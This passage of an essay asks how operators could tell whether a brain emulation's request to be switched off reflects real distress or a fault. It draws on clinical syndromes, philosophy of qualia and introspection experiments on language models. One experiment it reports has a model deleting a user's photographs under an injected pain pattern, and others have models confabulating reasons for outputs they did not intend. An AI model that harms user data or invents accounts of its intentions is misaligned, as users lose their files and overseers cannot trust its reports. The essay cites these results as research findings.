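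The same paper briefly considers stop requests. It says a suffering emulation could ask its operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups, and likens this to euthanasia. A few lines later it discusses who should be liable for defects that arise during uploading, but it does not consider that such a defect might produce the request.

### Widespread and local damage

A stroke destroys one part of the brain and spares the rest, which is why a patient can deny an obvious paralysis and still talk sensibly about the news. The errors that Linssen and Koene describe would probably occur throughout the emulation, because the same software would trace every neuron and the same time step would usually apply everywhere. The closest human comparison may therefore be poisoning or delirium rather than a stroke.

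This weakens the analogy with anosognosia more than the one with Cotard delusion. Most Cotard patients who have had brain scans had no gross damage, and Ms A came to believe she was dead during valaciclovir poisoning. But she also didn't know where she was or the date. A widespread fault in an emulation might well cause similar general confusion, which would give the operators many other signs that something was wrong.

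However, the same error can do much more harm in some parts of a network than in others. Minnick and colleagues built a fly network in which they estimated synapse strengths from the wiring. The cells that encode smells went badly wrong, while several other pathways worked.

Long connections might be especially vulnerable to tracing errors. Suppose that tracing software has a 1% chance of losing a nerve fibre in each millimetre. It would trace 98% of fibres 2 millimetres long, but only 37% of those 100 millimetres long. These numbers are invented, but any error that builds up with distance would disconnect distant regions from each other while leaving most local circuits intact. Pacella and colleagues linked anosognosia to damaged long-distance connections, so an emulation with this fault might resemble their patients. Local damage is also possible, for instance if a few slices of the brain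 tore during scanning.

### Three imagined faults

No one has observed a faulty human emulation, so any prediction of how its faults would affect what it says is conjecture, though the clinical cases at least suggest where to start.

An emulation could lose the signals from its body. Linssen and Lemmens (2016), in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, argue that an emulation would still need a simulated or robotic body. Much of the human brain deals with the body, and they think higher thought is inseparable from those parts. Since the brain receives only nerve signals, a simulated body that sends the right signals should feel like a real one. But builders might supply signals from the skin and muscles and forget those from the heart and stomach, which an emulation does not need to stay alive. The emulation might then say, "I do not feel my body from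 the inside," as the 18-year-old with encephalitis did.

That statement would be true and grounded. To conclude "I am dead", the emulation would also have to come up with a very strange explanation for the missing feeling and accept it. People with severe spinal injuries lose a great deal of bodily feeling but do not usually conclude that they have died, so lost input is probably not enough to cause the delusion in a human patient.

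Suppose the emulation can no longer compare the movements it intends with the movements it makes. On the comparator account of anosognosia, it might say it had raised its simulated arm when the arm had stayed still. Speaking is an action too, so the emulation might also intend to ask its operators to stop and wrongly believe that it had asked. It could complain, "I've told you ten times to switch me off," when the logs contained no such request. The operators would probably call this a confabulation. The ten requests never happened, but the complaint would be good evidence that the emulation had meant to make them. Extending the account to speech goes well beyond the clinical evidence, which mostly concerns limbs.

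A failed reality filter could make an emulation repeat a stop request from its past. A woman who agreed to be scanned because she was dying might have begged her doctors, in her last weeks, to stop treating her. If her emulation could not tell that this memory was old, it might use the same words to beg its operators to stop. Her request would have been justified when she first made it, but it would no longer describe what was happening. Medical records from before the scan might show the operators where the words came from. Schnider's patients mostly acted on memories of work and family, though, so an emulation with this fault may be more likely to say that it has to get to the office than to ask to be stopped. If it does think it is dying in pain, it could be terrified even though its body is fine.

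### When "I have died" is true

Doctors can recognise Cotard delusion from what a patient says because a living person who claims to be dead is wrong, but an emulation that says "I have died" or "I have no body" may be right.

Whether an emulation has died depends partly on what makes someone the same person over time. *Misbehaving Machines* (Shores, 2011) describes two positions that the roboticist Hans Moravec distinguished. On the body-identity position, a person lasts only as long as their body does. If the scan destroyed the original brain, that person is dead, and the emulation is someone new who has never died. On the pattern-identity theory, which Moravec preferred, a person is a pattern of activity and survives if the pattern continues in a computer. An emulation could then truthfully say "I have died" if it meant that its old body died, much as someone might say it after a cardiac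 arrest.

The claim "I am dead" is harder to defend. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) think that a person can survive as an emulation, and that this would be similar to regaining consciousness after a coma. On their view, an emulation that says "I am dead" is mistaken. Still, a healthy emulation might say it after learning that the original person had been declared dead.

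The statement "I have no body" is also ambiguous. Linssen and Lemmens distinguish the body an emulation experiences from the hardware that runs it. An emulation that walks around a simulated house has a body in the first sense, but it has no flesh or bones. Even "someone else is controlling my thoughts", which a psychiatrist would usually treat as a symptom of psychosis, could be accurate if the operators were editing the emulation.

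Statements like "I have died" are therefore poor evidence of a fault. Suppose one emulation in ten has a Cotard-like fault and every faulty one says "I have died". If healthy emulations said it as rarely as healthy people do, operators who heard it could be almost certain of the fault. But if 60% of healthy emulations also say it, hearing it raises the chance of a fault only from 10% to 16%.

Being an emulation also changes what the two-factor theory of delusions implies about judgement. A human patient has every reason to reject the idea of being dead, but an emulation that knows it came from a destructive scan has good reason to take it seriously. Even without the theory's second factor, impaired judgement, the emulation might conclude that it was dead after a strange experience, or simply because the operators had told it about the scan. The operators could not infer from this conclusion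 that its judgement was impaired.

More specific claims are less ambiguous. Miss X believed that only fire could end her existence, and an emulation that said the same would be wrong, since its operators could delete it. Anosognosia and confabulation are also less affected by this ambiguity, because operators can check whether a simulated arm moved or whether the emulation spent the morning at an office.

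### Searle's voice and Chalmers's reply

The analogy with patients also assumes that an emulation's words have something to do with its experience. The American philosopher John Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), describes how the two might come apart. Imagine that your brain is failing and doctors gradually replace it with silicon chips. Searle considers three possible results:

- Your mind and your behaviour both continue as before.
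- Your experience shrinks to nothing while your behaviour stays the same. When the doctors hold up a red object, you want to cry out that you are going blind, but you hear your voice say, "I see a red object in front of me."
- Your mind is unaffected, but you slowly become paralysed. Eventually you hear the doctors say that you have no mental life and that they might as well unplug the system.

In the second case, the voice could say "switch me off" while the person inside wanted to continue, or "I'm fine" while that person wanted to stop. In the third, an emulation could not ask for anything or object when its operators deleted it. Searle points out that something like the third case already happens to people with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can leave them completely paralysed but fully conscious.

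The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that the second case could not happen in practice. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Chalmers defends the view that if two systems have the same detailed organisation, meaning the same pattern of causes and effects among their parts, they have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. The fading-qualia argument for this view goes as follows:

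1. Suppose that a silicon copy of a conscious brain had the same organisation but felt nothing.
2. Someone could turn the brain into the copy by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that did the same job. The person's behaviour would never change.
3. Along the way, experience would have to vanish suddenly or fade gradually.
4. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron could wipe out a rich experience. Nothing else in nature seems to work like that.
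5. If it faded, there would be someone halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe would say that the players' uniforms were bright red when he saw only a faded pink. He would say he had a throbbing headache when he felt the mildest twinge.
6. Joe would be rational and have nothing wrong with him, and yet he would be mistaken about everything he was experiencing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that it is more reasonable to think the silicon copy is conscious.

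Unlike Joe, Searle's patient knows that the experience is fading but cannot say so. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could correspond to a new thought such as "I can't see anything," because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before and the chips are doing what the neurons they replaced did.

Both replies depend on the system working just as the original brain did. A damaged emulation works differently, so it may well have room for thoughts that the original brain would not have had, and a fault could disconnect those thoughts from its speech. Chalmers also concedes that people can be badly mistaken about their experience if something is wrong with them, as when some blind people insist that they can see. He sets these cases aside because the people's ability to form beliefs is impaired, and in such a system, "anything goes". A damaged emulation could be impaired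 in the same way, so its operators cannot rely on the fading-qualia argument to show that its statements match what it feels.

The argument may still help show that a damaged emulation feels something. If a healthy silicon copy would be conscious, then silicon can support experience, and it would be odd if damage made the material matter. The emulation would presumably have much the same experiences as a living brain with the same damage, however badly it described them.

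Some philosophers doubt that even an undamaged system would always notice changes in its experience. In Chalmers's second argument, flipping a switch between a neural circuit and a silicon one changes a person's experience of red to blue without the person noticing, which Chalmers considers absurd. In the blog post *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) replies that if the signals going to the front of the brain stayed the same, introspection could easily miss a real change. The philosopher Ned Block objects to describing Joe, the subject of Chalmers's first argument, as having nothing wrong with him, because the processes Joe uses to examine his own experience are failing completely.

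### The view that emulations would feel nothing

Searle thinks it is absurd to suppose that silicon could do everything neurons do. If only living tissue can produce experience, an emulation might feel nothing even while talking exactly like a person in agony.

*How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) includes Block's objection and shows how someone could hold a biological view of this kind without accepting Joe's strange predicament. Suppose that consciousness is a pattern of activity in brain tissue specifically, just as water is H2O and not any clear, drinkable liquid. As chips replace Joe's neurons, it becomes less and less clear whether he still has a brain, and equally unclear whether he still has his original, vivid experience. But he never has a faded one, so he is never definitely experiencing one thing while reporting another. Mogensen relies on disputed assumptions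 about vagueness and how the brain produces consciousness, and aims only to show that the fading-qualia argument can fail.

Bostrom and Shulman take the opposite view, that human emulations would be conscious if their fidelity were high enough. They do not say how high that is, so even someone who agrees with them could be unsure whether a badly damaged emulation would be conscious.

If emulations feel nothing, the three syndromes might still help to predict what damaged ones say, because speech depends on how the brain is organised. But a stop request could not be a sign of distress. Operators who are unsure whether an emulation can feel anything should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that it is distressed. If they think there is a 20% chance that it can feel, and an 80% chance that it is distressed if it can, the overall chance of distress is 16%. That may be too low to justify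 deleting the emulation, but it seems high enough to justify a pause, which would do little harm.

### Metzinger's warning

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2013) asks the reader to imagine sitting on an ethics committee that receives a grant application. For urgent scientific reasons, the applicants want to breed human infants with particular cognitive, emotional and perceptual deficits. The committee would presumably refuse. Metzinger worries that the first conscious machines would be like these infants, because their builders would make many mistakes at first. He concludes that nobody should create conscious suffering in artificial beings, or even risk it, without good reasons. In *Artificial suffering*, Metzinger (2021) calls for a global moratorium on artificial consciousness until 2050, which further research could shorten or extend.

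This warning fits early emulations well, since a flawed scan would give them deficits from the start. But unlike the infants, an emulation might remember being a healthy adult who had agreed to the scan. That agreement would have some moral weight, though Bostrom and Shulman advise against creating minds that will probably be unhappy, whether or not those minds would be glad to exist. The emulation's memories could also make its condition worse, because it would know what it had lost.

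Very severe damage might prevent suffering altogether. Metzinger argues in *What If They Need To Suffer?* (2015) that even a conscious robot could not suffer without a coherent model of itself. Operators should not be reassured, however, if an emulation says "I do not exist" and so seems to have lost that model, because Cotard patients say the same thing and many of them are in anguish.

The warning applies every time the operators restart a faulty emulation from its original scan. Before the first run, they could only guess that it might suffer. If it then asked to stop, they would need better reasons for a second run than they had for the first, even if they suspected a fault had produced the request.

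## Whether tests can separate a genuine request from a faulty one

If an emulation has said "switch me off" once and its operators have paused it, they can save its state and run a copy for a few minutes at a time to test it. Because the copy might suffer, they would want to learn as much as possible from each run.

The tests have to establish both whether the request is grounded, meaning that a wish to stop caused the words in the normal way, and whether the emulation is distressed. An emulation that calmly decides it has lived long enough makes a grounded request without being distressed. If an emulation keeps saying "switch me off" because of a loop in its speech system, the request is not grounded, but the emulation may still be miserable for some other reason.

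### Unanswerable questions

The operators could ask the copy about a conversation that never happened, such as what a technician in a green coat said to it last night. If it describes the conversation, they know that it can invent convincing details, and they should give less weight to the details of its request. They could also tell it, falsely, that they switched on a filter at noon, and ask whether its pain changed. If it often says yes to questions like this, suggestion can probably alter what it says about its pain.

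Passing the Confabulation Battery does not rule out confabulation. Belli and colleagues gave all 165 of its questions to the former office worker who thought his wife was drugging him. He answered every one correctly, including the 30 unanswerable ones, yet he was still confabulating spontaneously at the time. The battery detects only confabulations that questions provoke, and no validated test exists for spontaneous ones.

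Failing a test can also be misleading. Healthy people sometimes give opinions on issues that survey researchers have made up, perhaps because they assume that a question must refer to something real. A speaker who invents one answer may also be right about another. Bortolotti's patient Henry was wrong about the length of his marriage but right that he had a wife and four children. Likewise, an emulation that invents a conversation with a technician may still want to stop.

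### Speech, choices and reaction times

The operators could also test whether the copy acts as if it wants to stop. They might let it choose every few minutes between staying awake and a short pause, and find out what it would give up for the pause. They could time its responses to words about ending, as Nardone and colleagues did with words about disability. If its words, choices and reaction times all suggest that it wants to stop, it probably does. If it keeps asking to stop but always chooses to stay awake, a defect in its speech becomes more likely, although it may instead be afraid of the pause.

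Agreement does not show that the wish rests on anything true, as the case of the woman with the suitcase made clear.

Someone who knew the original person could rate how the emulation seems to be doing. Belli and colleagues had patients and their caregivers score the patients' difficulties on the same questionnaire. The woman with the imaginary journeys gave herself 7 points, while her caregiver gave her 20. The office worker and his caregiver nearly agreed, at 5 and 7. A wide gap suggests the patient is unaware of a problem. But a grieving relative might misjudge an emulation's distress, either by imagining it or by being unable to face it.

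Choice tests need control items. Beccherle and colleagues describe a picture test for anosognosia that asks patients how well they could do two-handed actions. It also includes one-handed and impossible actions, to catch patients whose answers make no sense. Operators could likewise offer the copy a few choices that almost anyone would make the same way, such as between fresh air and smoke.

According to Beccherle and colleagues, a patient can answer appropriately and be unaware again a few moments later. The operators may have tested the emulation at an unusual moment, so they would need to repeat the tests. Repetition can teach a human patient the expected answers, but each new copy of the emulation would start with no memory of the earlier tests.

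*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), which is about language models, proposes looking inside the system as well. If the same internal activity drives both what a model does and what it reports about itself, that is evidence that the report is grounded. Operators could check whether the activity that makes an emulation choose a pause also makes it say "switch me off". If it does, the request is more likely to express a real wish. But they would then learn little more about distress from the choice, because a single fault could have produced the activity behind both the choice and the words.

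### Removing the stated reason

A copy might say it wants to stop because of an unbearable hum in its simulated room. The operators can remove the hum without telling it. If the copy loses interest in stopping, the hum was probably the reason. If it asks again and now blames the light, it may have a lasting wish to stop that it cannot explain, or it may be making up each reason in turn.

Running several copies from the same saved state could help the operators judge whether a stop request is genuine. Each copy would need slightly different surroundings, because identical copies with identical input would normally behave identically. If ten copies all ask to stop but give ten different reasons, the wish is more stable than the explanations for it. If only two of the ten ask, the original request may have depended on chance details of its situation.

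As a control, the operators could leave the hum on for some copies and change something irrelevant, such as the colour of a wall. If those copies also stop asking, the hum may have been unrelated to their requests.

If an emulation wants to stop because it believes that it is dead, operators cannot remove that reason by changing its surroundings. They can only try to change the belief, by argument or by editing. A request that continues after the belief has changed did not depend on it, but one that disappears is harder to interpret, because the change may have removed the emulation's only way of saying that something is wrong.

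### Restoring a missing input

Suppose an emulation says it is dead, and its operators suspect this is because the builders left out the signals from the heart and stomach. The operators could supply the signals for ten minutes, withdraw them and supply them again, without telling the emulation when. If it asks to stop only while the signals are off, their absence is almost certainly part of the cause of the request.

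If the request stopped when the signals were turned on, the earlier distress would still have been real, just as a man who stops complaining of thirst after a glass of water was still thirsty before it. The operators would have found something that contributes to the request, and leaving the signals on might be a remedy.

Restoring an input may also do more than the operators intend. Cold water in the ear can briefly make patients aware of their paralysis, but Bottini and colleagues note that in healthy volunteers it also cools both arms and sharpens the sense of touch. In one patient who had disowned a limb, body temperature rose as the sense of owning it returned. It is hard to tell which of these changes matters.

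Bottini and colleagues also cite patients whose awareness returned temporarily after a simple intervention, such as a mirror or a verbal instruction. An emulation might likewise withdraw its stop request because the new signals are pleasant or because the operators paid attention to it. Supplying an equally pleasant signal that the emulation had never lacked would be a useful comparison.

### Reading the emulation's activity

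Operators could record every simulated neuron, which no doctor can do with a patient. To detect distress in the recordings, they would need a decoder, a program that recognises the activity that goes with it. The obvious way to build one has three steps:

1. Record the brain activity of many healthy people, some of whom say they are distressed.
2. Find a pattern that is usually present when people say this and absent when they don't.
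3. Look for the pattern in the damaged emulation.

The second step relies on what people say about how they feel, which is reasonable if they are healthy. The third assumes that the pattern and the feeling still occur together in the emulation. A fault may have broken that link, and the emulation cannot confirm that it is intact, because its reports are what the operators are trying to check. A fault might produce the pattern without any distress, as the faulty fly network signalled odours that were not there. Or the emulation might suffer in a way that no healthy person does, with a pattern that nobody has recorded.

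Researchers could test the marker without collecting reports by checking that the pattern appears when someone touches a hot stove and fades under anaesthetic. This would make the marker more trustworthy, but the test would still rely on earlier reports, because people know that stoves hurt and that anaesthetics work largely from their own experience and from what others tell them. The marker would also still be a marker for brains that work normally.

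Linssen and Koene point out that nobody yet has a general method for decoding what neurons' electrical pulses mean. The operators could therefore have a complete record of the emulation's activity and not understand it.

Testers might have more success tracing the words back to the activity that produced them. If the activity behind "switch me off" began in regions that normally handle goals and decisions, the request is more likely to be genuine. If it stayed within a loop in the speech system, the request probably isn't genuine. Testers wouldn't learn much about distress from either result.

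### Planting a known state

Operators can also test whether a speaker's reports depend on their supposed cause by producing that cause themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes such a test on Anthropic's language models. Lindsey extracted the pattern of activity that goes with a word such as "bread" and inserted it in some trials but not in others. Lindsey told the model that researchers might insert a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported noticing the insertion before mentioning the word and then named the word correctly. The best models succeeded about 20% of the time, and in 100 trials without an insertion they never claimed to notice one.

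An emulation's operators could test its reports by stimulating the simulated nerves of its left hand to produce warmth. If the emulation reports warmth when they do this and not otherwise, its reports about that hand depend on the state they describe. This would not show that its reports of dread do too, and inducing dread to test this would be cruel.

Lindsey also forced a model to output an unrelated word and then asked whether it had meant to. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. But if Lindsey had inserted the matching pattern into the model's earlier activity, it often answered that it had meant to say the word and made up a reason. If a fault left the same kind of trace in an emulation, operators who asked it "Did you mean to say that?" could therefore get a sincere yes.

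A speaker may also notice a real disturbance but misname it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts. Depending on where in the network they inserted the concept, one model detected up to 54% of insertions but correctly named at most 14%. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". An emulation could similarly be right that something is wrong with it but mistaken in calling it torture.

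While disturbed, the same model also answered yes to some questions that plainly called for a no. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of this with simple, direct questions, but it happened when they worded a question much like the real one about inserted thoughts. At one strong setting, the model answered yes in 16% of its coherent replies when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often to the real question at that setting, so this tendency does not explain the whole result. Operators should also ask a damaged emulation a few absurd questions worded like the real ones.

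In the opposite failure, a system does not report a state that affects its behavior. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, inserted a pattern that other researchers had linked to pain into three language models. The largest model never named pain in 2,880 trials, yet a simple decoder could distinguish the pain pattern from a sadness pattern with at least 98% accuracy. When offered a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, the model deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials with the pain pattern and at most 29% with the sadness pattern. Only asking the model how it was would not have revealed this difference. The decoder worked because Ferrara knew which pattern was present in each trial, and its accuracy does not show that the model felt anything.

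Choices can be misread too. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026), models wrote about two imaginary zones and then chose between them. Five of the seven models tended to avoid a zone that the researchers had paired with a negative pattern, even when every visible word was the same. But the effect was about as large when the passages described somebody else's visit. The models seem to have learned that the zone was bad, without any record of having felt bad there. An emulation that avoids a room may likewise have learned only that the room is bad, in which case its avoidance would be weak evidence about how it feels.

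### Comparing the emulation with the original

If the original person took a set of tests before the scan, the operators can give the emulation the same ones. Linssen and Koene propose testing both the neural network and the person. The network tests measure properties such as how often neurons fire, how closely their firing is synchronised and how the network responds to a stimulus. The tests of the person cover memory, planning, language, movement, social understanding and personal memories. The aim is for the emulation's results to match the original's closely, whether or not they are good, so the emulation of a person with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

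A difference between the original's test scores and the emulation's can suggest which kinds of error to look for. Suppose the original scored 0.05 on the two-run picture task, which detects confusion between present and past, and the emulation scores 0.42. The operators should suspect that some of what the emulation describes as happening now comes from old memories. They still wouldn't know whether the stop request does.

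Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive set of tests "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging fidelity, and nobody has settled which scores would be close enough to the original's. They also expect uploading to change a person's personality, needs, desires and goals, and suggest testing straight after the upload to limit this. A woman who never wanted to die might reasonably want to stop once she learns that she is a copy and that her family has buried the original. Her change of mind would show up as a mismatch with the original even though it was not a fault.

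A perfect match with the original would not rule out distress either. If the original was in despair when she agreed to the scan, a faithful emulation of her would start out in despair. The operators would then have good evidence that the emulation's request to stop was grounded, and strong reason to think she was suffering.

Linssen and Koene also suggest running versions of a model with different settings. If an emulation asks to stop when it runs in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, but not when the steps are half as long, false synchrony may be responsible. Operators would need several runs at each setting, since any small change could alter the emulation's later thoughts. Even a consistent difference would not show that the emulation was not distressed, because false synchrony might have caused both the distress and the request.

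Current methods are far from doing this for a person. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) compares 12 landmark simulations and finds that they model connections well but that researchers have done little to validate their behaviour. Carboncopies' *The Brain Emulation Challenge* lets researchers practise on artificial circuits whose structure and function the organisers know completely, and scores each reconstruction on how closely its structure, behaviour and activity match the original circuit. For a human emulation, the original person's test results would provide only a partial standard for comparison, with no independent measure of what the person felt.

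### One sign, two signs and a shared fault

No single test is decisive, so the operators would have to combine several. Combining them helps less if they can go wrong for the same reason.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 damaged emulations, 300 are distressed. Of the distressed emulations, 90% say "stop", and 40% of the others also say it because of various faults.

- **After the request.** "Stop" comes from 270 distressed emulations and 280 others. The chance that an emulation that says it is distressed is 270 ÷ 550, or about 49%, up from 30%.
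- **After a second, independent sign.** Suppose that 70% of distressed emulations and 20% of the others keep choosing a pause over staying awake. Among those that said "stop", this applies to 189 distressed emulations and 56 others. The chance of distress is now 189 ÷ 245, or about 77%.
- **If the same fault drives both signs.** Suppose instead that whatever makes an emulation say "stop" also makes it choose the pause. All 550 then show both signs, and the chance of distress stays at 49%.

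Real cases would probably fall in between. If, among the emulations that said "stop", 80% of the distressed ones and 60% of the others also chose the pause, the chance that an emulation that did both was distressed would be 216 ÷ 384, or about 56%. Operators who wrongly treated the two signs as independent would think it was 77%.

To tell which case they are in, the operators could repair the suspected fault in a copy and check whether both signs disappear together. They could also look for a second sign the fault is unlikely to affect. If they suspect the speech system, for example, a sign in the emulation's simulated heartbeat or sleep would be more useful than a written request to stop.

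### What silence would imply

In the same example, 30 of the 300 distressed emulations and 420 of the 700 others say nothing about stopping. The chance that one of these emulations is distressed is therefore 30 ÷ 450, or about 7%. This low figure is reassuring only if distressed emulations know that something is wrong.

Suppose some emulations have a fault like anosognosia and never ask to stop, while the rest still ask 90% of the time. The 5% and 32% used below are the rates of anosognosia for paralysis that Vocat and colleagues found. Nobody knows what the rate would be for distress.

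| Distressed emulations that are unaware | Chance of distress after "stop" | Chance of distress after silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| 5% | 48% | 9% |
| 32% | 40% | 22% |
| 56% | 30% | 30% |

If 32% of distressed emulations are unaware of their distress, silence lowers the chance of distress only from 30% to 22%. A request to stop also becomes weaker evidence, because a smaller share of the emulations that make one are distressed. At about 56%, operators can't learn anything about distress from whether an emulation asks to stop. Above that level, a silent emulation would be more likely to be distressed than one that asked to stop.

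An emulation could also stay silent because it has learned not to report its state, which is easier to correct than a lack of awareness. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that weakening a language model's trained tendency to refuse requests raised the share of inserted thoughts it reported from 11% to 64%. False reports also rose, from none to 7%. An emulation might similarly say more if its operators convinced it that complaining was safe, though some of the new complaints could be false.

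### When a fault produced the words

Suppose the operators put the chance that an emulation is distressed at 30% before it says anything. It then says "switch me off", and they trace the words to a loop in the speech system that produces them whether or not the emulation is distressed. The request is not grounded, and the words are not evidence either way, so the chance of distress goes back to 30% rather than falling to zero.

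Finding a fault can even raise the chance that the emulation is distressed. In the earlier case of a scan that missed the synapses that normally dampen pain, suppose every emulation with this fault says "stop", but only 60% are distressed. Before the operators found the fault, the chance of distress based on the request alone was 49%. Now it is 60%, even though the fault could explain the request without distress. An operator who dismissed the request as a product of the fault and restarted the emulation would be making a serious mistake.

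The tests could also support the request. The emulation admits that it doesn't know what the technician said, chooses the pause every time, gives the same reason in every copy and closely matches the original's test results. Nothing in its behaviour or activity suggests distress. It says it has finished the book it wanted to write and would like to stop. Operators looking only for suffering would find none and might keep it running. But its request is probably grounded, and they would have to decide whether it has the capacity to choose to stop.
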